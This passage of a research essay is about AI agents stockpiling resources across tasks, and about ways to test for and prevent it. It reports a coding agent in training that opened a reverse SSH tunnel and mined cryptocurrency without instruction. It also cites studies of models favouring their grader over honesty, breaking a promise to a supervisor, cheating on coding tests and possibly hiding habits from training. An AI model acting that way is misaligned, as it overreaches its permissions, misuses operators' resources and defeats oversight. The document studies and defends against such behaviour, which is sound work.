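These motives may also change after training. Redwood Research argues that if an agent has even a small long-term goal alongside a short-term one, the long-term goal may come to dominate when the agent reflects, because wanting reward now gives an agent little reason to make sure it still wants reward later. The change could then spread to other copies through shared memory, so an agent that left training with no interest in saving might acquire one from notes that earlier copies wrote. Redwood Research presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how often it would happen.

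### The ROME incident

A coding agent has already used computing resources during training for something its tasks didn't require. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team affiliated with Alibaba developed ROME, an open model for coding and other multi-step work. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money by running calculations.

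The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its reinforcement learning records, the suspicious traffic consistently matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed the agent starting the steps that produced the traffic.

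In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, a connection that starts inside a protected network and lets someone outside reach back in. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors meant for training. No task included instructions to tunnel or mine, and the agent didn't need to do either to complete the tasks. The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning with tools.

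This is good evidence that an agent in training can divert a valuable resource without being told to, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning taught ROME to mine. The paper's section on the incident leaves out how often mining occurred, whether it became more common during training, and whether those episodes earned higher rewards. As with copying a script, a score that ignored mining would not strengthen the habit on average, but chance could still strengthen it in a particular run.

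ROME might have copied the behavior from text about mining or computer intrusion. Some of the agent's commands might also have run mining software hidden in a package it had installed. The team's logs connect the traffic to the agent's tool calls, but the published account doesn't include the commands, so readers can't check whether this happened.

ROME's mining could have saved resources for later tasks only if a later episode had some way to use the coins. Mining may look like the clearest case of stockpiling so far because cryptocurrency keeps its value after a task ends and can buy almost anything. But the training system gave each task its own sandbox, and coins in a wallet there would have become useless to the agent if the sandbox disappeared with the only key. Coins in an outside wallet would have lasted, but a later episode would still have needed to find the wallet and its key.

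The account of the incident leaves out who controlled the wallet and whether mining earned anything. ROME's software can keep a to-do file from one session to the next, but the account doesn't mention the agent recording a wallet there or looking for one in a later episode. It also doesn't report whether the agent mined more when it expected more work. We therefore can't tell whether ROME was saving, gathering money for its own sake as the maze agent gathered keys, or repeating something it had read.

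The team responded by building training tasks with hidden security traps and examples of how to complete them safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that it also tightened the restrictions on the model. This kind of training can discourage mining whatever the motive was. But an agent that learns not to mine might still reserve an extra machine through the proper channels, because that wouldn't set off a firewall.

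## How to test for stockpiling and how to prevent it

The ROME team did not report whether the agent mined more when it expected more work. Developers could test for this by giving an agent the same task many times and changing only what it expects to happen afterwards.

### A test with three factors

Suppose the coding agent always has 12 credits and the same broken export to repair. Testers vary three facts about what comes next:

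- whether leftover credits, files and machines will still be there
- how many tasks will follow
- whether those tasks can use the leftovers

An agent that saves for later tasks has a reason to leave resources unspent only if they last, more tasks are coming, and those tasks can use them. In the earlier example, where spending $x$ credits on a task earns $10\sqrt{x}$, it would leave 11 credits if 11 similar tasks were coming. If any of the three conditions failed, it would leave none. Under the other explanations, it would leave the same amount whether or not the conditions held.

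| Explanation | Left when all three conditions hold | Left when any one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for later tasks | 11 credits | 0 credits |
| Frugality, with a charge of 2.5 per credit spent | 8 credits | 8 credits |
| Insurance within the task | 6 units of compute | 6 units of compute |
| A fixed habit of keeping 20% | 2.4 credits | 2.4 credits |

The insurance row describes the earlier agent that takes 10 units of compute in case a task is hard, but then needs only 4. To tell the last three explanations apart, testers have to change the present task. If they removed the charge, the frugal agent would spend all 12 credits. If they told the insuring agent in advance that the task was easy, it would take only 4 units. The agent with a fixed habit would keep its 20% after either change.

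Testers should also vary the number of later tasks. An agent that plans ahead would leave more credits when it expects more tasks, while one that has only learned to save whenever a prompt mentions future work would probably leave similar amounts each time.

The budget has to be tight enough that planning changes how much the agent spends. Suppose an agent with 12 credits plans ahead but is also frugal, and wants to spend only 4 credits on each task. It would have 8 left after the first task whether two more tasks were coming or none. If eleven more were coming, it would have to cut its spending to 1 credit per task, and the test could detect its planning.

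*Instrumental Choices* (2026) used a similar design to study behaviors such as resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. It varied eight conditions, including monitoring, permissions and how useful the behavior was, and ran each of ten models 168 times. A stockpiling test would need conditions about later tasks, and probably more runs. Three conditions with two settings each give eight combinations. Suppose the agent reserves a spare machine in about half of all runs, and 20 percentage points more often when all three conditions hold. Testers would need about 56 runs per combination, or 450 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between that combination and the average of the other seven. They would then have to check that the agent reserves the machine about equally often in the other seven, because a single condition could have caused the difference.

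A flat result may also mean that the agent ignored what it was told. May and colleagues' agents kept relying on saved variables even when told in the prompt that the interpreter would clear them. An agent could also take a sentence about future tasks as a hint to save, or suspect that it is being tested.

### Changing what a model believes

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research developed a way to change a model's beliefs without putting claims in its prompt (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They wanted to measure how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

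They used a language model to write about 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained two copies of the model being tested on opposite sets. One copy learned that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python while users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed AI models acting on them, so the copies couldn't simply imitate the documents. The measure is

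$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of answers that use style $f$. In the first term the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, and in the second they swap. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Changing one party's preference was not enough, because models assumed that other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favored the compact style and concluded that the leadership did too.

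Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training, while gaps between other parties changed little. In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, but 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, respectively.

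The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap was 86 percentage points for one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 for the other, up from 2. They then trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party for all three on short Python problems, but on three other evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. These checks are good evidence that the method detects real differences, though the finding about o3 comes from a single training run.

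#### Beliefs about later tasks

Højmark and colleagues suggest using the method for other tendencies that are hard to measure when a model suspects a test. For stockpiling, testers could teach one copy of the coding agent that agents like it keep a workspace for months and handle long series of related requests, and teach another copy that operators delete the workspace after every request. They would then compare how often each copy reserves a spare machine during the same repair.

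The first copy might reserve more machines only because it assumes that operators want it to. The documents therefore need to state the operators' wishes as well. Following the original design, one copy would expect later tasks but learn that operators want machines returned, and the other would expect no later tasks but learn that operators want machines kept. This would show which belief has more influence, but an agent could mostly obey its operators and still stockpile. Training four copies would reveal this, as in these invented results for how often the agent keeps a machine:

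| | Operators want machines returned | Operators want machines kept |
|---|---|---|
| Later tasks expected | 30% | 90% |
| No later tasks expected | 5% | 70% |

In the first column, expecting later tasks makes the agent 25 points more likely to keep a machine against its operators' wishes. The two-copy gap would be $30 - 70 = -40$ points, so looking only at that gap would be falsely reassuring.

All four sets of documents should also state that leftover resources don't affect the score. Otherwise an agent that aims only for a high score on the present task might save resources to raise it.

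The method may work less well for agents than for short coding problems. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to use the new facts in complex environments, even when they could recall them if asked directly. An agent working on a long repair might similarly never think about later tasks. Training on the documents could also change the model in ways unrelated to the intended belief.

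### Comparing ways of training

These tests show whether an agent stockpiles, but not why. To find out, researchers could train three copies of one base model on the same tasks and keep a fourth untrained as a control. The first copy gets isolated tasks, with a full reset after each one. The second is also scored on each task separately, but its files and credits carry over to the next task. The third has the same carry-over, and its reward for each action also includes later tasks' scores.

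| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Control, with and without later tasks | Saving learned before reinforcement learning |
| Isolated tasks against control | What isolated training does to that habit |
| No reset against isolated tasks | The effect of working among earlier leftovers |
| Multi-task episodes against no reset | The effect of credit for later scores |

The second and third copies should get the same sequences of, say, ten tasks, with a fresh context for each task and a full reset after the tenth, so that only the credit differs between them. If the earlier derivations are right, the second copy should learn to look for saved scripts but not to save scripts for later tasks, and the third should learn to do both. When the reward doesn't affect a habit, chance can strengthen or weaken it, so each kind of training needs several runs. The final test should also use unfamiliar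 kinds of task, since the model that learned to wait in AllocBench's ball game didn't do so elsewhere.

Parts of this experiment have precedents. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith proposes training models on episodes of different lengths and testing how far into the future their goals extend, for example by offering them a choice between fewer gold coins now and more later. He would start with models that don't yet understand that they are in training, since those have no reason to hide their goals. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares how often answers from different checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 express reasoning such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. It measures only models' written answers, so a stockpiling study would also have to record which resources they save.

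*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest existing example of the third copy. Its agent solves two similar tasks in a row and can save short programs, called skills, during the first. The agent gets an extra point for the first task if it completes both tasks and uses a skill from the first in the second. On sets of three similar tasks in AppWorld, the trained agent completed every task in 60.7% of sets, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on single tasks, and it generated an average of 1,475 tokens, compared with 3,613. But the single-task agent had no skill library, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra point.

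### Taking away the leftovers

The most direct safeguard is a full reset between tasks, which stops anything saved in one task from reaching the next. In training, this removes any advantage that saving in one episode could give to later ones, including an advantage that an outer loop might select for. Developers must rebuild machines and check them for leftover state. A reset can also leave an agent unprepared for deployment, where files may last, and it means training cannot penalize a wish to help later copies.

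Expiring budgets take less effort. If unused credits vanish when a request ends, the agent gains nothing later by saving them, although it can still keep scripts and machines. However, nobody can move credits to the task that would benefit most from them. Suppose two tasks share 12 credits, and the second earns twice as much as the first for the same spending. The best division spends 2.4 credits on the first and 9.6 on the second, for a total of 77.5. Two expiring budgets of 6 credits each would earn 73.5.

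Separate accounts for each request extend this protection to logins and permissions. These accounts are hard to maintain because companies usually grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while an agent's assignments can change every hour. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) argues that real systems can't limit permissions to single tasks.

Even where such limits are possible, they slow the work down. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent needs only read access to a code repository to summarize its open issues. The user then asks it to fix a failing build, which requires write access. An operator who grants both permissions at the start avoids the delay but gives the agent more access than its first task needs. The paper also cites tests in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

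Developers could train agents to take less access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes doing this with supervised training followed by GRPO, so that an agent tolerates temporary failures and asks for more permissions only as a last resort. This would leave the agent with fewer unused permissions, whatever its reason for requesting them.

### Taking away the credit

Developers who want state to carry over between tasks can instead cut off returns at each task boundary, so that an action gets credit only for reward from its own task. They also need to set the critic's value estimate to zero at the boundary, because it could otherwise include reward from later tasks. This removes the direct incentive to save, but it also teaches the agent to spend a shared budget on the first task. The method therefore works better when each task has its own budget.

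Cutting returns doesn't stop an outer loop from favoring learners that save. Krueger and colleagues address this with context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, a learner that saves in one copy can't return to benefit from it until after the next comparison.

The method requires several learners and copies of the environment that don't affect one another. It nearly eliminated the extra saving in most of the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. It would also do little when every attempt comes from the same language model, because the learner that inherits the savings has the same parameters as the one that left them.

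### Charging for what the agent keeps

Penalizing an agent for unused resources discourages saving without forbidding it. If two equal tasks share 12 credits and the agent loses 1 point of reward for each credit it carries over, it should carry over about 3.4 credits instead of 6. Its total reward from the tasks, before the penalty, then falls from 49.0 to 47.8.

Penalizing leftover credits can also encourage waste. The frugal agent that is penalized 2.5 for each credit it spends uses 4 and leaves 8. Adding a penalty of 1 for each credit left would raise its spending to about 11, even though the task and the penalty for spending stay the same.

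Charging for unused resources also discourages the agent from taking extra in case a task is hard. In the compute example, a charge above about 0.017 per unused unit would make the agent take 4 units instead of 10 and fail the 20% of tasks that are hard. Developers can avoid both problems by letting the agent freely return what it doesn't need and charging only for what it keeps.

### An agent in a sealed room

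*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that would gain nothing from resources in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types replies and rewards. It chooses actions only for reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and every remaining step earns zero. The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards are fixed, so reserving a machine outside the room would not help it.

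The argument holds only if no information leaves the room while the door is closed, nobody tampers with the computer, and the agent's set of hypotheses includes a correct description of its surroundings.

The agent might mistakenly suppose that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that an operator it had tricked could change that number after leaving. To rule this out, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favor hypotheses that need little memory to predict an episode. Their last assumption is that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true hypothesis does.

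Given all this, they prove that the agent eventually stops having any reason to seek outside power, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe. They offer only informal arguments for the period before that. The algorithm is also far too demanding to run, and the agent could still give its operator convincing but wrong answers.

A coding agent could not do its job in such a room because it needs networks, shared files and outside services. Cohen and colleagues also specify that their boxed agent maximizes reward for one episode, whereas a trained language model may have other goals or habits that its rewards never tested.

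### Keeping the useful kinds of saving

For the same reason, safeguards in training may not remove a habit the model already had, such as copying its scripts. Training the agent on tasks where saving lowers its score could weaken the habit, although an agent that tries to keep its goals from being changed might hide the habit instead. Resets and expiring budgets in deployment limit what an agent can keep, whatever its reason for saving.

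Operators won't want to delete everything, because scripts and notes can save a lot of work. Wang and Xu point out that building a tool takes a fixed amount of work up front, which is worthwhile only if similar tasks recur. If storing a script takes 500 tokens and each reuse saves 2,000, storing scripts is worthwhile when the agent expects at least one reuse for every four scripts.

Developers should be careful about rewarding preservation in general. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) studies an extra reward for keeping future tasks possible and shows that the basic form of this reward can give an agent a reason to interfere with people. For example, the agent might take food from someone to keep it available for a later task. A coding agent with a similar reward might hold on to a machine that a colleague needs.

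A narrower reward, like the extra point Wang and colleagues give for a skill that the next task uses, encourages an agent to save tools without directly rewarding it for leaving credits or machines for later tasks. In deployment, operators could keep reviewed scripts and notes but have credits expire and machines shut down after each request. They should also revoke each request's logins, so that a login saved in a note doesn't work in the next session.
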